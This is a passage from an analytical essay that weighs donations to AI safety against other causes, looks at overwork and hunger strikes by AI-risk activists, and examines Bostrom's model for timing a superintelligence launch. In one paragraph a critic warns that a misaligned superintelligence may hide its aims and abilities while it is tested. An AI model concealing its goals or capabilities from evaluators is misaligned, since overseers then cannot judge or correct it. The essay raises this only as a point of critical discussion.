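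Karnofsky mentions that the prior can also be log-normal, which means that charities differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. This allows a few to be hundreds of times better than the typical one. Suppose that a typical charity is a tenth as good as malaria prevention, while the calculation for AI safety gives 40 times as good and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. In powers of ten, the prior is −1 and the estimate is 1.6. If charities typically differ from the middle one by a factor of about three, or half a power of ten, the formula gives

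(−1 ÷ 0.25 + 1.6 ÷ 1) / (1 ÷ 0.25 + 1 ÷ 1) = −0.48,

and 10 to the power of −0.48 is 0.33.

| How much charities typically differ | Middle adjusted estimate for AI safety | Average adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of about 3 | 0.33 times malaria prevention | 0.56 times |
| By a factor of 10 | 2 times | 7.5 times |

The averages are higher because they include a small chance that AI safety is extremely effective. Switching from the narrower prior to the wider one changes the better choice from malaria prevention to AI safety, without any new information about AI.

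There is also no good data to settle which prior is right. The post *On Priors* discusses how to choose one, but its readers doubted that published cost-effectiveness figures were accurate enough to use, recalling that one for deworming had been badly wrong. Karnofsky calls priors hard to justify and says he trusts the intuitions behind his argument more than the mathematics. The eradication of smallpox supports a wide prior, but it is a famous success chosen in hindsight, and the thousands of forgotten failures support a narrower one.

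Karnofsky objects to the idea that "any imaginable probability of success" is enough, and he doesn't claim that his argument rules out all work on extinction. One chance in 8 billion is so small mainly because $5,000 is a tiny part of a large effort, though it may sound like the kind of probability he has in mind. A voter has a tiny chance of deciding an election for the same reason. If $10 billion would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each $5,000 would cut it by one in 200 million and save 40 lives on average. It is uncertain whether $10 billion would cut the risk by anything like a percentage point, but a donor can judge that without relying on tiny probabilities.

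Even a donor who accepts the wide prior should reduce the figure of 40 times to something like 7.5.

### Hens, pandemics and people not yet born

Some donors would say that this comparison leaves out the best option, which is campaigning to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. These campaigns help about ten hens per dollar, with a range from 3.6 to 29, according to a discussion under Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*. The group combined an outside evaluator's estimate of 11 hens per dollar for one charity with the charity's own figure of two. It raised the charity's figure by a factor of 6 to 15 because the campaigns also make changes happen sooner, then cut the result by 70% because additional donations achieve less than past ones.

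At ten hens per dollar, $5,000 helps 50,000 hens. If each hen spends one year out of a cage as a result, and saving a child's life adds 40 years, the hen and malaria donations do equal good if sparing a hen a year in a cage is worth 1/1,250 of a year of human life. To match AI safety at $1 million per microdoom, it would have to be worth about 1/31 of a year of human life.

People disagree about such weights by far more than that. The lowest nonzero weight in Rethink Priorities' short quiz for donors counts a shrimp's welfare as 0.1% of a human's. A reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement objected that a weight based on neuron count would be about a millionth, a thousand times lower. Some donors also count it against malaria prevention that the children it saves will later eat animals. But preventing extinction lets 8 billion people go on eating meat, so the same objection applies to AI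 safety.

The evidence for pandemic prevention is weaker than for malaria prevention but stronger than for AI safety. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, about the toll of COVID-19 by some estimates, by 0.01 percentage points. On average it saves 2,000 lives at $5,000 each, the same as malaria prevention. The programme can be worthwhile without preventing extinction, and enough pandemics have happened for people to estimate how often they occur, but the effect of a particular programme is still largely a guess.

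Counting future people greatly increases the value of preventing extinction, but by less than many people assume if the risk stays high. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the usual calculations assume a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is high now but soon becomes very low. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries in total, including this one. With 10 billion people per century, averting a microdoom then saves 50,000 lives, compared with 8,000 when only present people count, and the break-even price rises from $40 million to $250 million.

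If every century carries the same risk of extinction, removing all the risk from this century would add the equivalent of just one century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk per century is 20% or 1%. So a person who thinks the world will always be dangerous has less reason to spend everything on preventing extinction now. Many people who work on AI safety would reply that AI is a danger humanity has to get past only once, and that a well-aligned AI could make later centuries much safer. That might be true, but it is a forecast about thousands of years, and there is hardly any evidence for it.

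### Splitting the money

A donor who can't decide between these views could split the $5,000 between the two causes. If she averages the values instead, one cause may get all of it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she should count only well-evidenced results, in which case malaria prevention is worth one and AI safety is worth nothing, or that she should trust the calculation in which AI safety is worth 40. The average value of AI safety is then 20, so it gets the whole $5,000, even though she is only half convinced by that calculation. Averaging favors views with large numbers, so if she is unsure about several of them, the most extreme may determine where all her money goes.

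Rethink Priorities tries to avoid this by modeling the decision as a negotiation between worldviews over a budget. Nash bargaining, one of its six methods, scores each possible split under each worldview, multiplies the scores, and picks the split with the highest product. If *x* is the share that goes to AI safety, the score is 1 − *x* under the cautious view and 1 + 39*x* under the other. Their product is highest when *x* is about 0.49, so she gives $2,440 to AI safety and $2,560 to malaria prevention. If AI safety were worth 4,000 under the second view instead of 40, the split would hardly change.

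Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives two main reasons for spreading money widely: people can't be confident enough in any one view to bet everything on it, and the best opportunity for the first $100,000 may no longer be the best after $500,000. The second reason, diminishing returns, hardly matters to a donor with $5,000, which is too little to use up anybody's best opportunity. Her reason for splitting the money has to be uncertainty about her values or a dislike of the risk that it does nothing.

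But that dislike is about her own record rather than the people she wants to help. They benefit from the total that all donors give, and other donors already fund both causes. If she wants to save as many lives as she can on average, she should give the whole amount to whichever cause she thinks is better after adjusting for weak evidence. Splitting makes more sense if she is unsure whether she should maximise the average.

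### Who else is paying

The value of her donation also depends on how much others give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave away about $34 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of it went to AI and 7% to preventing biological catastrophes. AI's share was larger than in the past. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million to reducing AI risk in 2025. Longview gets much of its own money from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, so adding up such figures can count the same dollars twice. As a rough check, 1,100 people at $200,000 each would cost $220 million a year.

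Much more money may come from people who got rich from AI. The OpenAI Foundation announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* estimates that Anthropic's founders, staff and investors who sympathise with effective altruism might eventually give $27–76 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Nobody knows how much of this money will arrive, or when, because much of it depends on share prices and on people keeping promises.

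If the new money arrived evenly over ten years and a third went to AI safety, the field would have 5 to 12 times as much money as it does now. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would do a fifth to a twelfth as much good, and on the median researcher's beliefs, saving a life would cost about $780 to $1,900 instead of $150. AI safety would still beat malaria prevention, but it might not after the adjustment for weak evidence. Returns could also fall faster than this, because the field lacks experienced supervisors and money can't quickly produce them. Some of the new money would also go to malaria prevention, which would make the next life there more expensive to save.

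This is a reason to give to AI safety soon, before the large sums arrive. Rethink Priorities says waiting can make sense for some donors, who may earn high returns on their investments in the meantime, but it advises donors concerned about AI safety to give more now.

Large funders can also offset a small donation. If she gives $5,000 to an organisation that a foundation would have funded fully anyway, the foundation gives it $5,000 less and spends the money on its next-best grant, so she has in effect paid for that grant. Her money does more where large funders can't or won't give. Rethink Priorities, for example, can't legally support political candidates. A group that campaigns to slow AI companies down may also have trouble getting money from those companies' shareholders, or may not want it.

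Finding such a group is hard for someone with $5,000. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a reader explained that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates to advise people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. A smaller donor has to do the research herself or trust a fund to do it.

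## Working on AI safety at the expense of one's own health

Some people who work on AI safety give up exercise and rest to work longer hours. In September 2025, three men went further and began hunger strikes to press AI companies to stop developing more powerful AI. Even someone who cares far more about the work than about their own comfort has reason to ask whether such sacrifices help the work.

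### Three hours of exercise

Suppose the woman with ten free hours takes a full-time job in AI safety. She works 45 hours a week and is wondering whether to spend three of them on exercise. To get as much done in the remaining 42, she has to achieve more in each hour:

45 ÷ 42 = 1.071, or about 7% more.

She could also make up the difference by working for about 43 years instead of 40, but exercise can't add those three years just by preventing early deaths. At British death rates, a man of 25 loses on average only about a year and a half of working life by dying before 65, and a woman loses even less. Preventing all of those deaths would lengthen a man's 40-year career by about 4%. The gain therefore has to come mostly from better work, less sick leave or a later retirement, and a later retirement won't help if AGI makes her research unnecessary in five years.

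A Swedish trial came close to testing this trade-off. Von Thiele Schwarz and Hasson (2011), in *Employee Self-Rated Productivity and Objective Organizational Production Levels*, studied 177 employees at six dental workplaces. Some spent two and a half working hours a week on compulsory exercise, some worked two and a half hours less, and the rest carried on as before. All three groups treated more patients than in the previous year. The people who exercised reported getting more done and taking less sick leave, but the number of patients rose most among those who worked shorter hours. Six workplaces are too few to prove much, but the trial suggests that people can work 6% fewer hours without getting less done, and that rest may help as much as exercise.

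Of course, she needs the 7% only if the three hours come out of her work. If they replace television, her work loses nothing.

### Counting risks in working time

An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum applied similar reasoning to cycling. Its author assumed that cycling a mile across Oxford carries a risk of 0.04 micromorts and driving it carries 0.005, but that cycling saves ten minutes, which the cyclist spends working. The cyclist has 50 years of work left, at 60 hours a week and 48 weeks a year. That is 144,000 hours, or 8.64 million minutes, so the extra risk costs

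0.035 × 8.64 million ÷ 1 million = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds of work.

The post's figure of three minutes comes from dividing by 100,000 instead of a million. Cycling is the better choice with either figure, and by a wide margin with the correct one. The calculation leaves out non-fatal injuries and the benefit of the exercise.

The same method can justify medical treatment. The author put the risk of a general anaesthetic at ten micromorts, so an operation is worth having if it raises the patient's productivity by more than 0.001%.

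A companion post, *The rules of effective altruism*, is stricter about risks that people take for fun, concluding that, to a first approximation, altruists shouldn't go hang gliding. A hang-gliding trip carries an eight-in-a-million chance of death, which shortens the life expectancy of someone with 50 years to live by about 210 minutes. An egoist might accept that, but if the person would otherwise save 100 lives, the trip also puts those lives at risk, and the total expected loss rises to about two weeks of life.

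The expected loss from hang gliding is eight millionths of a 144,000-hour career, or 69 minutes of work, which is probably less than the time spent getting to the hill. If someone may watch a two-hour film instead of working, the effect on the people they would save is no reason to avoid hang gliding either. That effect matters more for large risks. At the earlier figure of nearly 40,000 micromorts, the expected loss from climbing Everest would be about 5,800 hours, or two years of this person's work.

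### Long hours and burnout

Working longer doesn't always mean getting more done. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel used records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. Nobody assigned the hours at random, and making shells is tiring, repetitive work, so the threshold could be higher or lower for research. But tiredness can also impair a researcher's judgement and lead them to waste a month on a bad idea.

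The evidence on illness is also observational. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that working at least 55 hours a week caused about 745,000 deaths from stroke and heart disease in 2016. In the studies they pooled, people who worked those hours had about a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40 hours. People who work very long hours often also differ in income, stress and type of job, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the deaths were among people aged 60 to 79, so the danger is distant for a 25-year-old researcher.

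Burnout is a near-term risk of overwork. The World Health Organization describes it as exhaustion, cynicism about one's job and reduced effectiveness, all resulting from chronic stress at work. Suppose an AI safety researcher raises her week from 45 hours to 55, which adds 480 hours over a 48-week year. If burning out would mean losing a year of work (2,160 hours), the longer week increases her expected output only if it adds less than 22 percentage points to her chance of burning out that year. If the extra hours achieve half as much as ordinary ones, the limit is 11 points. If burnout would also make her leave the field with 20 years still to go, the limit falls to about half a point.

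Someone who expects AGI in two years has less future work to lose to burnout, so they can accept more risk of it in return for a real gain. But a short deadline doesn't make very long hours more productive. Pencavel found that when munitions workers worked 70-hour weeks, the extra hours added little to their output even in that same week.

### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk people's lives. Reichstadter planned to continue until Amodei agreed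 to meet him.

A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. According to the magazine Dazed, he wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if every other major company in the West and China did the same.

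Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet carried on for a time, and Reichstadter fasted for 30 days. Neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

Other people worried about AI disagreed about whether the strikes were a good idea. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a hunger strike can work either by coercing its target or by attracting attention. The commenter thought Anthropic wouldn't give in and expected the news to reach only people who already agreed. Seeing only harm to the striker and to others who might copy him, the commenter reported the post to the moderators. Another commenter thought effective altruists dismissed protest too quickly. He had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests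 and was about 90% confident that they work, but he didn't know whether this applied to hunger strikes.

Supporters also had reasons for choosing Anthropic as the target, although many considered it more careful than its rivals. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* noted that many Anthropic employees care about safety and might start arguing among themselves if someone was starving at the door. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, so he would look inconsistent if he were responsible for any action against the strike.

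Several national newspapers and broadcasters covered the strikes, so the critic was wrong about how much attention they would get. But he was right that others would copy the strikers. Trazzi said he wouldn't have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and another hunger strike began at Anthropic the following year.

Trazzi also claims a larger success. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to join, and he answered "I think so." In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, a page about his film of the strike, Trazzi calls this the film's main impact. His evidence is that Hassabis gave the answer a couple of weeks after the film's release, and that friends at DeepMind had commented on the film. It cost about $13,500 and got 87,000 views, with an average view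 of less than two minutes.

The timing suggests that the strike may have prompted the question or made Hassabis more willing to answer it, but nobody has shown that it did either. Hassabis also had his own reasons for the answer. As quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he went on to say that he had long hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI approached. He was also answering a hypothetical question, not making the public commitment that Trazzi wanted.

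The strikes did give Trazzi a larger following. In March 2026 he organised a march in San Francisco. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that it drew dozens of people, while Trazzi put the number at nearly 200. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that about 400 people joined another march in July. People can march without fasting, so these turnouts are not an argument for more fasting.

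On 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender began posting daily updates from a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. Callender wants the company to stop building AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and add a message headed "AI might kill everyone" to its products. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender would also stop if something else became a better use of time, or if certain measures of health fell below preset limits. The first condition is the right one to consider, but somebody who hasn't eaten for a week is badly placed to judge whether it has been met. Trazzi had two doctors to tell him when to stop. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender, who is 22, was on the tenth day of the strike on 2 December.

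A supporter of Trazzi's film argued that even a 5% chance of everyone dying makes it reasonable to take significant risks, and said he wanted people to feel supported in taking them. But whether a hunger strike is justified depends on how much it reduces that chance. Weeks without food can cause lasting harm or death, and the first meals afterwards can also be dangerous. If a month's fast carried a 1% chance of death (an invented figure), it would make the striker safer only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. That is about a thousand times the reduction expected from a whole working life under the simplest career model.

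An altruist considering a month-long hunger strike has to compare it with the work it displaces. For someone with 80,000 working hours left, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of 800 hours, and the strike itself takes about 160. It would have to do as much good as nearly six months of ordinary work, even before counting the value of the striker's life beyond work or the harm to people who might copy the strike. It's hard to see what a fourth or fifth strike would add that a march or a film wouldn't.

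### Does fear help people work?

In November 2025, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group that Reichstadter had also helped found, disappeared after a violent quarrel with its new leader. He was still missing three months later. According to Morgan, the man's friends said he had been under a lot of stress and was consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister. An adviser to the group asked activists to stop telling people that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. The leader had already begun to move the group's message away from extinction because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

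Nobody knows how far fear of AI caused this crisis, and one case can't show how common such distress is. Voluntary surveys of effective altruists or safety workers can't easily show it either. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about mental health, while those who have burned out and left may never see it.

Readers of the 2022 calculation of a young man's risk from AI disagreed about whether dwelling on one's own death helps. One guessed that if he were a wartime general or a Manhattan Project scientist, he would care less about work-life balance and stay focused on the problem. The calculation's author partly agreed. He thought AI safety suffers from seeming abstract and remote, and that thinking about a personal risk could correct that impression.

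But the same reader worried that fear would make people less playful and imaginative. He thought a vivid sense of danger might suit people carrying out a clear plan, but not people still working out what the problem is. He wondered whether researchers who study cancer or aging find the thought of dying from it motivating or just depressing, but nobody in the discussion had any evidence.

His distinction is plausible, and it counts against fear as a motive for research. Employers in the field say they most need people who can judge which research is worth doing, and he expected fear to damage the kind of thinking this requires. Work also does little to relieve the fear, since a whole career might lower a person's own risk by only ten micromorts. Someone whose fear keeps them from sleeping has a health problem and should treat it as one, whatever they think about AI.

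### How much morality may demand

All these calculations treat health as a means to better work. That can help a conscientious person who would otherwise feel guilty about resting, but it makes rest justified only if evidence shows that it improves her work. If a good trial found that exercise increased her output by only 3%, she would apparently have to stop exercising.

A reader of the post on cycling disliked this way of thinking. She said people can't really live as though every part of their life served one goal, and advised anyone who felt they were making a sacrifice to stop, because they were probably closer to burnout than they thought. Her advice is sensible, but she still justifies enjoyment partly by its effect on work. A simpler answer is that her health matters because she is a person too, which is reason enough to look after it.

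But strangers matter too. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. If the median AI researcher's beliefs are right, a safety career saves up to 52,000 lives in expectation, or about 0.65 per hour of work. Hardly any evening off is as important as the lives a person could expect to save by working instead.

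Samuel Scheffler replied to such arguments in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own interests extra weight. But even if she counts her own life a thousand times as much as a stranger's, an hour of work is still worth as much to her as reducing her own risk of death by 650 micromorts, or about $6,500. She could justify taking an hour off only if she valued it at more than that.

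Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) proposes another limit, that nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their part. If each of the 150 million or so American adults who see at least a moderate risk from AI gave one hour a year, that would equal the work of 75,000 full-time workers. Each person's duty might then end after that hour. This limit seems too lenient, because most people think that if two children are drowning and one of two bystanders walks away without saving either, the other should save both.

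In practice, even Singer's principle lets her keep much of what she needs to stay healthy. Under it, she has no reason to work extra hours that add almost nothing to what she gets done, and she should exercise if that helps her work at least as much as the lost time hurts it. The philosophers disagree about whether she must work during hours when she could work well but would rather be with her friends. Some limit on what she owes seems right to most people, including most of those who work on AI safety, but nobody has found a convincing way to say where it lies.

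## Accepting AI risk for the chance of a much longer life

The calculations so far count only the dangers of advanced AI, but it might also cure aging. Someone who cares mostly about her own survival could therefore want it soon, even if it might kill her. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when that would make sense. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and the paper does not sharply distinguish it from AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to persuade people that preventing extinction should come first, so the paper surprised many of his readers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day.

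### Now or never

In the simplest version, the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

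(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be one third.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. If the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years means a death rate of 2.5% a year. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life is twice as good after the launch, the limit in the 60-year case rises from one third to two thirds.

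The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year lifespan, which Bostrom assumes without argument. An AI could do what its developers want and still fail to cure aging. This table shows the highest risk worth accepting if a successful launch has only some probability of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40 years. The last column discounts the future by 3% a year, so each year of life counts about 3% less than the one before.

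| Chance that a successful launch brings 1,400-year lives | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Discounting matters so much because it shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, but 40 years only to 18. Someone who discounts at 3% and gives the cure a 10% chance should refuse a 10% risk of extinction, which is the median estimate among AI researchers. Someone who doubts that AI will deliver the cure may also doubt that it could kill everyone, since both depend on how powerful AI becomes. Without discounting, even a 1% chance of the cure justifies a 25% risk of immediate death, which few people would accept.

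### How long to wait

Launching later could be safer, because researchers would have more time to work on alignment. Bostrom's second model assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If p₀ is the risk of launching today, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r measures the speed of safety progress. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

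or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than people's chance of dying during that year.

The results for a starting risk of 50% are:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | None | 142 years |
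| 1% | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 1 year | 1 year |

If future years are not discounted, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die waiting for hardly any gain in safety, and when it is very fast, a short delay removes nearly all the risk. Long waits make sense when progress is moderate. Discounting matters most when progress is slow, because it makes the distant centuries of a longer life count for little compared with the ordinary years that a failed launch would take away.

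But discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, someone who discounts the future wants the better years to start soon.

### A short pause at the end

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. A 16-month pause would therefore remove nearly half the risk, compared with about 7% for 16 months before AGI exists, when risk falls at 5% a year.

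In one scenario, AGI is five years away and an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk. If people can choose only how long to pause, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If they can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This brings the launch forward by five years.

The case for hurrying depends on that burst of progress, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration. He also assumes in the model that the finished system does no harm until somebody launches it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and to Anthropic's chief executive, Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide both its aims and its abilities. If so, being able to test the real system could help much less than Bostrom expects.

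He does consider imperfect tests. In his version, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so a single pass is only weak evidence of safety. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance.

### The cost of a year's delay

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. At a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. But Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The model's rate is too high because most people alive today are fairly young, with about 40 years left, so most of their deaths are still a long way off.

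For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom calculates that the best delay is eight months. Using a death rate of 0.78% in the same formula raises this to 11 years. The true answer is somewhat lower, because people alive now would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it is still many times his eight months.

A one-year delay would lose at most 62 million of the people alive today, equivalent to 7,750 microdooms. It would save more of them than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.78 percentage points. Someone who accepts the worried experts' 20% risk should want the delay if it removes at least 4% of that risk, and someone who accepts the median researcher's 10% should want it if it removes at least 8%. If the risk is only the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%, the delay would not reach this threshold even by removing all of it.

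A selfish person of average age and health would want roughly the same AI launch date as someone who cares equally about everyone alive, because the launch would kill or save the selfish person along with everyone else. The two differ in how much effort they should put into getting that date.

### The young, the old and the ill

People of different ages should want AGI to arrive at different times. *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, made this argument before Bostrom did. The writer wanted AGI to arrive as late as it could while still saving him and the people close to him, which would give researchers as much time as possible to make it safe. He had never heard anyone else say this. He thought many people might secretly agree, which could explain some of the opposition to a pause, but he had no idea how likely that was.

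The table shows the chance that a person will be alive after a successful launch, if a launch today would carry a 20% risk and that risk falls by 10% a year. The first two rows use ordinary death rates for men. The man in the last row has an illness that gives him a 50% chance of dying each year.

| Person | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 25 | 80% | 88% | 96% |
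| Man of 60 | 80% | 84% | 65% |
| Gravely ill man | 80% | 3% | Almost 0% |

The 25-year-old does best by waiting 20 years, since he has only about a 2% chance of dying in that time. Even if safety work removed 1% of the remaining risk each year, the 20-year wait would raise his chance of a much longer life from 80% to 82%. The 60-year-old would want a delay of about six years. The ill man would want the launch today, since he would almost certainly die during a delay that helps the other two.

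If the gain in lifespan were smaller, the risk worth accepting would differ more between people of different ages. If superintelligence left everyone with 60 years to live, a 20-year-old who already expects 60 should accept no risk for the sake of a longer life. Someone with 20 years left could accept a 67% risk, and someone with five years left could accept 92%.

*Saying the quiet part out loud* describes the resulting politics as a negotiation over whom to leave behind, with little room for compromise because nobody can adequately compensate people for dying just before a cure. But age doesn't fully determine what people want. Bostrom notes that grandparents may prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake. Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, strongly opposes hurrying.

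Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait. He rejects the objection that people who reach 70 have already had a full life and the young have the stronger claim, which would favour a later launch. He argues that people mostly tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that they valued staying alive, but not that they would risk their lives for a cure.

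The conflict would be less severe if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if medicine soon cut age-related decline by 90%, people would be less likely to die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than they now are during a ten-year wait. Someone who wants a longer life could therefore support medical research, including research with less powerful AI, instead of an early launch of superintelligence.

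### Who counts, and who agreed

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in this paper and leaves out future people. Including them would change his results more than adjusting the death rate does. If humanity's survival would bring 800 billion more people into existence, each microdoom means an expected loss of 808,000 lives instead of 8,000. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it averts 77 microdooms instead of 7,750. Even someone who gives a future person a hundredth of the weight of a living one should accept a year's delay for half the reduction in risk that Bostrom's view requires.

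The sharpest critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong said the paper's choice of moral view had determined its conclusion in advance. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. He also thought any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone already alive lived happily.

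Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it deserves some weight and was working out what follows from it, as his earlier papers had done with the opposite view. He also thought that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on the present population than on preventing climate change. Another reader cited a survey in which people, when asked directly, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. But caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all, and even a little concern makes a large difference in the calculation that gives them a hundredth of the weight.

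Some philosophers think the view fails on its own terms. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues against every version of the idea that people have no duty to create happy lives. Others doubt that so many future lives are at stake. In the comments on *Saying the quiet part out loud*, Matthew Barnett argued that values will keep changing even if the first powerful AI systems share ours. Solving alignment now might then only delay a future we would find alien, which would make its value more comparable to that of curing aging. Another commenter replied that gradual cultural change is much less bad than AI exterminating humanity. That seems right for anyone who cares whether there are people at all, though the reply doesn't show that our values would last.

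The critics also object that people want more than long and pleasant lives. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, for instance, mentioned wanting the world not to end and to live in a world one understands. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of death in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

If he is right, they can't be valuing lifespan as Bostrom does. A person with 40 years left who refuses a 1% risk of death in return for 1,400 years values the extra 1,360 years at less than about five months of ordinary life. Some people may feel that way, while others may refuse because they don't believe the offer or object to risking everyone else's life. Nobody in this debate cites a survey on the question, so Haggstrom's guess remains untested.

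The model also treats a given chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of that fraction of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One critic noticed that, by the same calculation, it would be worth killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. If a fair lottery chose the survivors, each person would have the same prospects as in the original gamble. Most people would still find the lottery monstrous, which suggests that they care about more than average lifespan.

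Haggstrom's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The comparison with surgery supports him, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission and this operation would have 8 billion patients. Bostrom told Kulveit that people can study the risks and benefits of an operation without deciding who should make the choice. That is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result.

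A long delay also raises a problem of consent, because a dying man who would gladly take the gamble hasn't agreed to wait. Since no date will suit everyone, a vote may be the fairest way to choose one. If people voted only in their own interest, the result would probably favour waiting, because half the world's population is younger than about 30, though many of them are too young to vote.

### What one person can do about the date

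Bostrom often writes as if someone could turn a knob to set the launch date, though he points out that nobody has such control. One person can't choose the date any more than the level of safety. The creator of the 2023 lifetime simulation, in which most people either died from AGI or lived to see aging solved, therefore compared the things that a person can actually do:

- Safety work turns some deaths from AGI into survival. He put the effect at a few microdooms or more per person.
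- Healthy living prevents some deaths before AGI. He guessed that it adds about one percentage point to a person's chance of surviving.
- Cryonics might rescue someone who dies too early.
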